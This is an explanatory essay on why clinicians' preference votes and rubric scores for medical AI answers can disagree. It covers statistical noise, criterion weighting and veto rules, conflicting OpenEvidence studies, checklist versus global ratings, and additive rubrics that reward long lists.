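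Some ties matter for safety, because when both answers score −1, the winner is still unsafe. A model could win many of these votes and have a high failure rate without any clinician choosing the less safe answer. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria available, but this figure doesn't separate pairs of good answers from pairs of bad ones.

These results weaken the interpretation of the MOOVE leaderboard that clinicians often prefer answers they themselves consider less safe. They don't affect the claim that preference rank is a poor measure of how often a model fails, because a vote records only which answer the clinician preferred. The contradiction rates are also limited, because they come from only the 19% of the platform's votes that had complete data, and some clinicians may have adjusted their scores to match their votes.

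### When chance produces a reversal

Any average from a limited sample will differ from the true value, and its *standard error* measures the typical size of that difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a mean as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of independent questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

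Preference and rubric scores each have their own random error. If two models are truly equal on both measures, a study will still find one of them slightly ahead on each, and chance determines which one. If the errors are independent, different models will lead on the two measures half the time.

If one model is truly better by one standard error on both measures, each measure has an 84% chance of favouring it and a 16% chance of favouring the other. If the errors are independent, the chance that the measures disagree is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 27%. In practice the errors are correlated, because the same experts usually judge the same answers, and an unusually good answer raises both a model's votes and its scores. The last column of the table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.5.

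| True difference on both measures | Chance of disagreement, independent errors | Chance of disagreement, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| Half a standard error | 43% | 29% |
| One standard error | 27% | 19% |
| Two standard errors | 4% | 4% |

Reversals should therefore be common among closely matched models even if experts are perfectly consistent. The split result from Yan and colleagues on bowel disease, where neither difference was significant, would not be unusual for two equally good sets of answers. In the AI scribe study, reviewers with no real preference would give the AI notes a lead of at least 89 votes to 74 about 14% of the time.

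The psychiatrists' preference for ChatGPT over MIND is based on 380 judgements, but only ten people made them, and four of the ten accounted for ChatGPT's whole lead. Treating each psychiatrist as one observation widens the 95% interval from 53–63% to at least 49–66%, which includes an even split. The wider interval is the relevant one for predicting what other psychiatrists would prefer.

Miller shows how large this kind of correction can be. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The same problem arises in a clinical study when one physician judges many cases or many physicians judge the same case.

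Models also add randomness because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models are compared on the same questions, this variation usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. Those tests mostly covered tasks that software can mark, such as mathematics and coding, so the balance may differ for medical advice. Either way, researchers who collect only one answer per question can't tell whether a model scored lower because it is worse or because it happened to give a poor answer.

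Software that marks answers against a rubric also introduces error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications because they left out factors such as the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions.

Very few votes can change a close ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena could change which model came first. They looked for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would usually matter much less. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written prompts, were more robust. MOOVE's adjusted leaderboard may be similarly sensitive. Several models changed rank after the team reversed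 contradictory votes, although at most 6.1% of the votes checked for contradictions conflicted with the clinician's harmlessness or accuracy scores.

Statistical significance only partly protects against chance reversals. *Beyond Power Calculations* recommends estimating the risk of a Type S (sign) error, an estimate in the wrong direction. If the true difference is half a standard error, a study will reach significance only about 8% of the time, and about one in eleven of those results will favour the wrong model. The rest will exaggerate the difference by a factor of about four or more.

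*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test whether a difference exceeds a chosen minimum. This seems more useful for a rubric gap of 0.05 on a five-point scale, which may be too small to affect anyone's choice of model even if it is real.

### Checks for pooling and chance

The simplest way to keep case mix from distorting a comparison is to give every model the same cases. Wang compares using different cases to giving one student this year's exam and another last year's, where the higher mark may only mean that the exam was easier.

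Shared cases also allow an analyst to calculate the difference between two models on each case and then average those differences. This paired analysis is more precise because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × r)

Suppose experts judge X and Y on the same 100 cases, half of them hard, and X averages 4.0 and Y 3.8. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, each mean has a standard error of 0.08. Ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval for X's lead of −0.02 to 0.42, which includes zero. If the correlation between the two models' scores across cases (r) is 0.7, the paired interval is 0.08 to 0.32.

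When models have already answered different cases, an analyst can calculate each model's average for each kind of case, then combine the averages using the same weights for every model. In the first example, equal weights for easy and hard cases would put X ahead of Y, 4.0 to 3.8. This method works only for kinds of case that both models answered, so it can't estimate how a text-only model would handle ECGs. The categories should be based on features of the case, such as specialty or prompt length, rather than features of the answer. Response length is unsuitable because a model's tendency to write too much or too little is part of what the experts are judging.

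A mixed-effects model can make a similar adjustment for many groups of cases at once. The version in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the group of questions and random error. It assumes that questions are equally related within every group. If some groups contain near-duplicates and others don't, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends are a useful check.

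To show a reversal, a study also needs an uncertainty interval for the difference between the models on each measure, calculated to account for raters and cases that appear more than once. If either interval includes zero, the study hasn't established that the two measures favour different models, however many expert votes it collected.

The last check compares each expert's vote with that expert's own rubric averages for the same two answers. If the votes mostly follow the scores, the reversal comes from how the analyst combined the cases, from the size of the score differences, or from votes on tied answers. If experts repeatedly vote for the answer with the lower average, and do so more often for one model than the other, pooling can't be the cause. The experts may be giving some criteria more weight than the average does, or responding to something the rubric leaves out.

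## How the weighting of criteria can reverse the result

An expert who cares mainly about accuracy can prefer the answer with the lower rubric average without contradicting any of their own scores, because the average weights every criterion equally.

### When weights change the winner

Suppose an expert scores answers A and B on n criteria, and dₖ is A's score minus B's on criterion k. The rubric average favours A when the mean difference is positive:

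(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n > 0

Now suppose the expert gives each criterion a weight wₖ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The weighted judgement favours A when:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0

If answer A scores at least as high as answer B on every criterion, no choice of weights can put B ahead. Different weights can rank the answers in opposite orders only if each answer scores higher than the other on at least one criterion, in which case some weights favour A and others favour B.

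In the following example, A is more accurate and safer, while B is more complete, clearer and better sourced.

| Criterion | A | B | Difference (A − B) | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 4 | +1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Safety | 5 | 4 | +1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sourcing | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

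B scores higher with equal weights (4.2 to 3.8), but A scores higher with the unequal weights (4.4 to 4.1). If accuracy and safety have the same weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally, A moves ahead once accuracy and safety together carry more than 57% of the weight, compared with 40% under equal weighting.

The weighted difference equals the unweighted average difference plus n times the covariance between the weights and the differences. The covariance is positive when A does better on the criteria that matter more to the expert. Here the unweighted average difference is −0.4 and the covariance term is 0.7, so A leads by 0.3. The expert's weights can therefore easily reverse a small lead in the rubric average, but reversing a large one takes very uneven weights or large differences on the criteria the expert values.

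The same arithmetic applies to the psychiatrists who preferred ChatGPT to MIND. ChatGPT scored 0.11 higher on accuracy and MIND scored 0.30 higher on completeness, so ChatGPT has the higher weighted average only if accuracy counts more than about 2.7 times as much as completeness. The weight on safety makes no difference because the two models' safety scores were equal. A ratio of 2.7 is plausible for medical advice, but we can't tell from the averages whether the psychiatrists used it.

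### Choosing the criteria is already weighting

Leaving a criterion out of a rubric gives it a weight of zero. If the rubric in the example left out clarity, A and B would tie at 4.0. If it also left out sourcing, A would win by 4.3 to 4.0. Succinctness also decided the result in the AI scribe study, as did conciseness in the comparison of radiology impressions.

Splitting a criterion into several items gives it more weight in the overall score. Suppose the rubric's designers replace the single accuracy item with three, covering facts, guidelines and reasoning, and also split safety into three. If each answer keeps its original accuracy and safety scores on the new items, A wins by 4.33 to 4.11, because six of the nine equally weighted items now measure accuracy or safety. If the designers instead split only sourcing, into the quality of the sources and the ease of checking them, B's lead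 grows from 0.4 to 0.5.

This double counting is harder to spot when criteria overlap only partly. Fujiki and colleagues scored both accuracy and consistency with guidelines, and an answer that contradicts a guideline will often lose points on both. Highly correlated scores can be a sign of overlap, but they can also come from a halo effect, in which the rater's general impression of an answer influences every score. One remedy is to give each group of related items a fixed share of the total, so that adding an item changes the weights only within its group.

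Even when a rubric weights all criteria equally, whoever wrote the list made a judgement about what matters. HealthBench and PanCanBench at least make that judgement visible by attaching points to each criterion.

### Veto rules

Suppose answer C scores 1 for safety and 5 for everything else. Its equally weighted average is 4.2, the same as B's and higher than A's. A *veto rule* disqualifies an answer for one sufficiently serious error, whatever its other scores. A rule that rejects any answer with a safety score of 2 or less would eliminate C but not A or B.

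UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) gives a real example of an error that might justify a veto. OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, made errors that included a dangerously high drug dose. Clear headings and good references would not make up for that dose, and might make a doctor more likely to trust it.

A very large weight on safety is a poor substitute for a veto, because it also magnifies small differences between acceptable answers. If safety has a weight of 0.8 and the other four criteria have 0.05 each, an answer scoring 5 for safety and 3 for everything else beats one scoring 4 for safety and 5 for everything else, by 4.6 to 4.2. Under a veto, the difference between 4 and 5 for safety would not matter, because both are acceptable. HealthBench's penalties fall between the two approaches because they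 apply only when a response has a particular fault, but enough points earned elsewhere can still offset them.

Vetoes are sensitive to mistakes by raters. Suppose each of three raters wrongly flags a safe answer as dangerous 5% of the time, independently. If one flag is enough for a veto, the rule rejects 14% of safe answers. If two raters must agree, it rejects only 0.7%, but it accepts dangerous answers that only one rater flags.

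### Opposite verdicts on OpenEvidence

Two studies from 2026 show that much can depend on the choice of criteria, though the studies also differed in other ways. In June, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by a team at NYU Langone Health. Soon afterwards, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that OpenEvidence outperformed general-purpose models on their question set, Real-POCQi.

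| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions | 100 from clinicians using the hospital's private version of GPT | 620 from physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Evaluators | 12 physicians | 149 physicians |
| Judgement | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared on each criterion |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
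| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |

This conflict is between two sets of judgements on separate criteria. Neither study asked for an overall preference, so the results do not show experts' votes contradicting their rubric scores.

According to the *Nature Medicine* paper's *Peer Review File*, three physicians scored each answer without knowing which system had produced it. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, averaged 3.24 and 3.17, and Google's AI Overviews averaged 3.27. All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity, which the NYU team interpreted as a weakness in communication rather than knowledge.

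Feng and colleagues measured the *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence was ahead on all five criteria:

- Accuracy: 24.7 points (95% interval 18.4 to 30.8).
- Verifiability: 26.2 points (19.5 to 32.8).
- Clinical utility: 29.6 points (21.5 to 37.4).
- Completeness: 30.9 points (23.0 to 38.6).
- Source quality: 38.8 points (31.7 to 45.8).

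The choice of criteria favoured the winner in both studies. Real-POCQi left out clarity, OpenEvidence's worst criterion at NYU, and the NYU rubric left out source quality, OpenEvidence's best criterion in Real-POCQi. Feng and colleagues also had two criteria related to sourcing, which may have counted it twice. But the effect is small, since OpenEvidence's average win difference is 30.0 points across all five criteria and 28.4 without those two.

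Different weights can't reconcile the studies either. OpenEvidence led on every criterion in Real-POCQi, so it would come first under any weighting of those five. The NYU team reported the same two tiers of systems on all four of its criteria, with OpenEvidence in the lower tier. If that is right, no weighting of those four could put OpenEvidence first. The team also described OpenEvidence's correctness as "comparable", though, so the gap on that criterion may have been small. The studies disagree even on completeness, which both measured, so the main cause must be some other difference in their designs.

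The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Each study drew its main questions from users of a product on the winning side, and doctors may ask OpenEvidence different questions than they ask a general chatbot. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the studies also disagreed on questions from HealthBench. In the NYU study, a panel of three general-purpose models graded the HealthBench answers, and the general-purpose models did better. In the other study, physicians compared the answers, and OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy (3.3 to 25.3).

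Formatting may also have mattered. The NYU team copied OpenEvidence's answers from its website and kept each system's formatting, arguing that layout is part of what clinicians use. Feng and colleagues got the answers through OpenEvidence's programming interface, partly to avoid copying errors, and displayed every system's answers in the same style, which could have removed some of the clarity problem. They also tested OpenEvidence in June 2026, about four months after the NYU team last did, so the product may have changed. Finally, they matched physicians to questions in their own specialty, which the NYU team is not known to have done.

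A veto rule could give a third result. The NYU physicians flagged harmful content about equally often for all systems (p = 0.55), so a veto based on those flags would barely separate them. But when the team sorted physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers, it counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information for OpenEvidence, compared with 4 each for GPT and Claude and 2 for Gemini. A veto on such omissions would count most against OpenEvidence. The comments were optional, however, and the team devised the categories only after reading them.

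### The dispute over the two studies

OpenEvidence, which won the study, also helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues, who have no affiliation with the company, fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis, but not in the recruitment. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Its lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have helped it but can't account for the whole lead.

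Spichak (2026) reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence publicly attacked the NYU study, demanding a retraction and an apology and alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests.

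Kucharski reported in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence objected to the tests on technical grounds. The company argued that general-purpose models had already seen the public test questions, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices. In one example, an answer scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. OpenEvidence also pointed out that the NYU team added its physician evaluation only after peer reviewers had criticised the original tests. Kucharski confirmed from the review history that the reviewers had raised such concerns, and noted that OpenEvidence had also promoted its own perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.

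These objections are much stronger against the automated tests than against the physician evaluation, because the NYU clinicians' questions had never been public. One reviewer said the physician evaluation should be the main evidence, and the team agreed. Some objections do apply to the physician evaluation. UpToDate criticised the sample as small and impossible to reproduce, and the NYU team has released only some of the questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that physicians' ratings would favour general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational.

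Feng and colleagues add that the NYU evaluators all came from one institution and scored each answer in isolation. They consider direct comparison more accurate than a rubric, which has to define in advance what makes an answer good. But their own evaluators also used criteria chosen in advance. In the main analysis, these evaluators had to judge source quality without seeing any citations, so they could rely only on sources mentioned in the text or on their general impression.

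Neither study shows which system is better for doctors in general. Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on difficult cases. A doctor who does this weights sourcing heavily for lookups and reasoning heavily for second opinions, so a single set of weights would misrepresent the doctor's priorities in at least one of these tasks.

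### A therapy model with only a narrow lead on safety

A psychotherapy study shows how an overall judgement can give a criterion almost no weight. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reply better to people seeking mental health support. The training rewarded empathy, active listening, trust, patient autonomy, support for self-motivated change, and safety. The researchers then used 600 posts from online support forums to compare the model's replies before and after this training.

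The trained model won nearly 100% of the overall comparisons but only about 54% of those on safety. GPT-5 made these judgements by playing 50 patients, with profiles drawn from a survey of people with recent mental health conditions, and the majority decided each comparison. On nearly half the posts, therefore, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's reply overall but judged the untrained model's reply safer. The comparisons recorded only which reply was better, so the safety differences may have been small.

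The profiles GPT-5 used to play patients help explain the low weight on safety. Each one listed how important the patient considered empathy, active listening, trust, autonomy and self-motivated change, but none included a rating for safety.

Six licensed clinicians compared the replies to 100 of the posts without knowing which model wrote each one. They also preferred the trained model on every criterion, but much less decisively. Beikzadeh and colleagues' agreement figures imply that the clinicians' majority vote for overall preference favoured the trained model on 64 posts and the untrained one on 27, with 9 ties. Individual clinicians agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.05 for overall preference and 0.18 for safety. The near-100% result therefore describes the preferences of GPT-5's simulated patients and overstates how strongly clinicians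 favoured the trained model.

In the training experiments, adding criteria also diluted the existing ones. An earlier version of the model, trained only on empathy and safety with equal weights, beat the untrained model on safety in 69.8% of comparisons. When the team added four more criteria, the figure fell to about 54%. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to spreading the training pressure over more goals. They also tried leaving out active listening because it overlapped heavily with the other criteria. That version won fewer overall comparisons than the full one, so active listening still had some effect.

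Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that safety should be a "hard constraint", which would mean rejecting unsafe replies before comparing the rest. But their training method adds safety to a weighted sum, where enough empathy can outweigh a loss of safety.

### Estimating the weights experts use

Asking experts how much each criterion matters is simple, but their stated weights may not match their choices. If a study collected votes and criterion scores for the same pairs, an analyst can instead estimate the weights with logistic regression:

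P(expert chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ)))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but with a weighted sum of score differences in place of the difference in strength. The regression finds the coefficients that make the observed votes most probable. If the coefficient is 1.2 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, a one-point lead on accuracy counts three times as much as a one-point lead on clarity. With everything else equal, a one-point lead on accuracy would give A a 77% chance of winning the vote, and the same lead on clarity would give it a 60% chance.

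The constant b₀ measures any advantage of answer A that the criteria don't explain. If A is always the answer on the left, b₀ shows whether experts favour the left position. If A is always from the same model, a positive b₀ means experts like something about that model's answers that the rubric doesn't measure.

This method needs votes and scores from the same expert, so it cannot be used with either OpenEvidence study. MOOVE is better suited because it collected both.

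The main difficulty in estimating weights from expert votes is that criteria tend to be correlated. If the more accurate answer is nearly always the safer one too, the votes don't show which quality led the expert to choose it. Only the few pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is safer can separate the two. One sample of votes might give accuracy a weight of 0.5 and safety 0.1, and the next might give the reverse, although both sets of weights predict votes almost equally well.

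In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of r between two criteria multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1 / (1 − r²), and the effect in logistic regression is similar. A correlation of 0.9 makes each weight's standard error about 2.3 times as large. The estimate of their combined weight can still be precise. An analyst could then be confident that accuracy and safety together dominate the experts' choices, but not that safety matters less than accuracy.

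More votes make the weights easier to estimate, but pairs designed to separate the criteria help more. For example, researchers could pair an accurate answer that omits a warning with a less accurate one that includes it. They could also merge criteria that raters can't tell apart, and test the weights on votes that the regression hasn't used.

Even precise weights can be misleading. If experts adjust their scores to justify a vote they have already cast, the regression will partly measure those justifications. It may also average over experts who want different things. If half care only about accuracy and half only about completeness, the pooled weights will suggest that experts value both, even though none of them does.

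### Dawes's case for equal weights

Unequal weights may fit experts' choices better without producing better decisions. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) argued that a simple sum with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than expert intuition. In one of his examples, a university admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with how faculty rated the students later. An equally weighted sum of measures from the applicants' files reached 0.48, while a sum with weights estimated by regression reached 0.38 when applied to new students.

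Dawes argued that experts are good at judging which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them consistently. Regression combines them consistently but can fit noise in a small sample. Equal weights avoid both problems. On this view, a reversal might mean that the experts' overall votes are less reliable than the rubric scores, even if the experts chose the rubric's criteria well.

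But Dawes tested predictions against outcomes observed later, and studies of AI answers rarely include such outcomes. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim any of these clinical systems will improve patients' health. Without outcomes, researchers can't check whether equal weights or a physician's own weights pick the more helpful answer. An analyst who only wants to predict which answer physicians will choose needs to know the physicians' own weights.

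Equal weights also work best when good qualities tend to occur together, because most reasonable weights then give nearly the same ranking. Reversals arise when those qualities conflict. If answer A is safer and answer B is clearer, the choice of weights decides which one wins. Dawes's argument also doesn't rule out a veto, because a sum of scores can rank acceptable answers well but be a poor way to detect an answer that recommends a lethal dose.

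## Qualities the rubric omits and the pull of presentation

No set of weights can explain a preference that depends on something the rubric doesn't score. Suppose two clinical notes get identical scores on every criterion, yet nine out of ten physicians prefer the same one. They may have noticed a real strength that no criterion covers, such as a treatment plan the patient could actually follow. Or the note may have looked more competent because it was longer and better laid out. The physicians' votes are the better guide to quality if they saw a real strength, but the rubric scores are better if length or layout swayed them.

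Votes and scores alone can't separate these explanations, but further tests could. Researchers can change an answer's length and layout while keeping its medical content fixed. If the votes shift, presentation is affecting them. Researchers can also ask experts why they preferred an answer, turn the reason into a new criterion, and have other experts score the answers on it without knowing how anyone voted. If those scores predict the votes, the original rubric probably left out a real quality. A third test is to point out the errors in both answers and let the experts vote again, since a preference based on polish should weaken once they learn that the polished answer is wrong.

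The results would still need interpretation, because a vote for the better formatted answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Bold type, for example, can help a doctor find a dose quickly. The effect of length is even harder to isolate, because adding a useful warning also makes an answer longer.

### What clinicians found hard to put into a rubric

Some of the best evidence for omitted qualities comes from clinicians who tried to write down what they wanted. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Hyperscribe, an AI agent that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and medical history, compared three to five versions of Hyperscribe's output, and chose the best and worst. The clinician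 then wrote criteria that had to score the best version above the worst. A second clinician repeated the process independently.

These rubrics were therefore built to match overall preference. The clinicians had the most consistent trouble doing this for treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up appointments and imaging orders. One reviewer said the criteria tended to be "very generic" and missed the nuances of particular situations. Patients' emotions were also hard to capture.

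Another problem arose when a clinician told the patient a personal anecdote and Hyperscribe recorded it as the patient's own history. A criterion could easily forbid that error, but only if the person writing the rubric had seen it or thought of it. Many omitted criteria may likewise be easy to state once an output has gone wrong.

Clinicians sometimes had little to write down. One reviewer described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system. Requiring a gap between the best and worst outputs may have led clinicians to write criteria for differences they didn't much care about.

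The clinicians agreed that a good note is accurate and concise, summarises the conversation instead of transcribing it, and puts information in the right sections. A rubric can cover all of these qualities, but experts may still score them differently. In 18 of 107 comments from live use, clinicians complained that notes were too close to a transcript or too compressed. According to Shah and colleagues, the right level of detail depends on the type of note, the specialty, billing requirements and personal style. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and employs the lead author, has an interest in showing that its rubrics work, but here the paper reports their weaknesses.

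*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) offers a more optimistic view of putting expert judgement into words. Senior experts evaluated the same AI outputs and explained their reasoning in structured interviews. A small group turned the transcripts into written standards, then revised them against examples until outside experts could apply them consistently. Experts from different professions emphasised different things but followed similar steps. This suggests that close questioning can put much of what looks like intuition into words. But consistency doesn't prove that the standards are complete, because revising them until everyone applies them the same way may remove the parts that depend on individual judgement.

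AI outputs can score well on a rubric and still leave experts dissatisfied. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a study of physiotherapy for low-back pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 received median ratings of 8 ("competent") or 9 ("proficient") for their initial diagnostic reasoning. Yet in the study's qualitative part, expert clinicians found weaknesses in logical coherence, patient-centredness, empathy and especially intuition. Raters also left 20% of the scores for conceptual reasoning blank, compared with at most 7% for any other criterion, perhaps because they found it hard to judge. A longer rubric could have included empathy and patient-centredness, but intuition would be much harder to define.

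### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

Medical educators have studied the same problem for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates perform a task at each of several stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner may tick items on a checklist or give a *global rating*, a judgement of the whole performance. A global rating is like an overall preference, except that it concerns one candidate at a time.

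In 1998 Glenn Regehr and colleagues found that experts' global ratings were more consistent across exam stations than checklist scores and better at separating levels of training. A year later, Brian Hodges, Regehr and others compared medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors. The experienced doctors did best on global ratings and worst on checklists, probably because they can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a student who asks everything earns more checklist points.

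Later results are more favorable to checklists. Among internal medicine residents in their first four years of training, only one of 27 stations had global ratings that rose with experience while checklist scores did not, and both rose equally at 13. This doesn't directly contradict the 1999 result, because these residents were all still in training, while the earlier low checklist scores came from doctors with years of practice.

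The format of the rubric items may matter too. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound, and both the checklist and the global rating distinguished levels of expertise. The paper suggests that the checklist succeeded because it scored each item from one to five instead of yes or no. Graded items can give credit for how well something was done, not only for whether it was done. If that is right, the problem is more likely to affect rubrics made of yes/no criteria, such as HealthBench's, than graded ones like MOOVE's.

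*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* recommends choosing "clinically discriminating" items, which separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. But according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count. A quality missing from one panel's rubric might therefore have appeared in another's.

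Completing a checklist can influence the global rating that follows, just as a vote can influence later scores, and this would hide any reliance on qualities outside the list. *The risks of thoroughness* avoided this by having examiners score 39 students with checklists and another 57 with global ratings alone. An AI study could likewise have one group of experts vote and another score, but it could not then show whether experts' votes contradicted their own scores.

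### How additive rubrics reward long lists

A rubric is *additive* if it awards points for listed items and never deducts any. Suppose a rubric for a question about unexplained weight loss gives one point for each of 20 reasonable tests. A physician who orders only six tests, all on the list, scores 30%. A model that lists 30 tests, including 17 of the 20, scores 85% even though the other 13 are unnecessary. Deducting half a point for each unnecessary test would lower the model's score to 52.5%, and deducting a full point would lower it to 20%, below the physician's. The additive rubric doesn't measure restraint, and an expert choosing between the two plans might well prefer the shorter one.

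Critics have raised this problem about a widely quoted result in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview on five "Grey Matters" cases, which ask how to manage patients when there is no single right answer. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

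A letter to *Science*, which the blogger allenlimd reproduced in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the rubric mainly measures how much an answer lists. One question offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as screening for food insecurity. A question about antibiotics gives no points for certain wrong choices, but the letter describes this as an exception.

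The rubric's creators had already acknowledged much of this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues developed the cases and rubrics for an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), and several of them later worked on the *Science* study. They wrote that a higher score reflects a more comprehensive answer and that no particular score marks good care. They also noted that the rubric didn't penalise wrong answers, and that physicians using GPT-4 might have scored higher "merely through verbosity alone". The *Science* study doesn't include additive scoring among the five limitations it lists.

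A time limit gave the physicians another reason to be brief. Goh and colleagues allowed them one hour for up to five cases, and those using conventional resources spent about 11.5 minutes on each case.

Still, length is unlikely to explain the whole 55-point gap. GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same rubric, although language models generally write much longer answers than physicians. If o1-preview scored higher by listing more, it must also have listed many more items that the expert panel considered reasonable. Rescoring the answers with deductions for unnecessary items would show how much of the lead would remain.

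Another part of the study compared o1 with two physicians on real emergency patients. The team capped every list at five diagnoses, according to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which limited the advantage of long lists. In the published results for 76 patients, o1's list included the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases at triage, when the patient had just arrived, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians. The letter describes these percentages as how often the correct diagnosis came first, but a correct diagnosis counted anywhere in the list. The cap doesn't remove the advantage of long lists completely, because a physician who names only two diagnoses has fewer chances to be right than a model that names five.

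allenlimd also argues that the AI's advantage is small or absent where the scoring rewards focused judgement. One example is a set of six diagnostic cases that asked for three diagnoses and three next steps. The difference there wasn't statistically significant, but Brodeur and colleagues estimated that o1-preview was 20.2 percentage points ahead of physicians with conventional resources, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9. Six cases are too few to show that the lead is small.

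The letter also gives the example of a plan of more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The graders gave the plan 1 out of 2, meaning "helpful". Unnecessary tests carried no explicit penalty, but the long list didn't earn full marks either.

These experiments show how an additive rubric could produce a reversal, but they don't show that one occurred, because none of them measured which answer physicians would rather follow.

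### What predicts clinicians' votes on MOOVE

Elhassan and colleagues tried to measure whether clinicians' votes followed safety or presentation. They used logistic regression, the method described earlier for estimating weights, to predict the votes in 5,168 comparisons from different groups of features. They judged each regression by its McFadden pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ℓ(model) / ℓ(null)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a regression gave to the votes clinicians cast. The null model ignores every feature and gives each answer a 50% chance. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the features predict votes no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the regression gave every vote cast a probability of 100%. Pseudo-R² isn't the percentage of votes explained. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the answer the clinician chose is easier to interpret,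 and equals 0.5 raised to the power of 1 minus the pseudo-R².

| Features in the regression | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusals and advice to escalate care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

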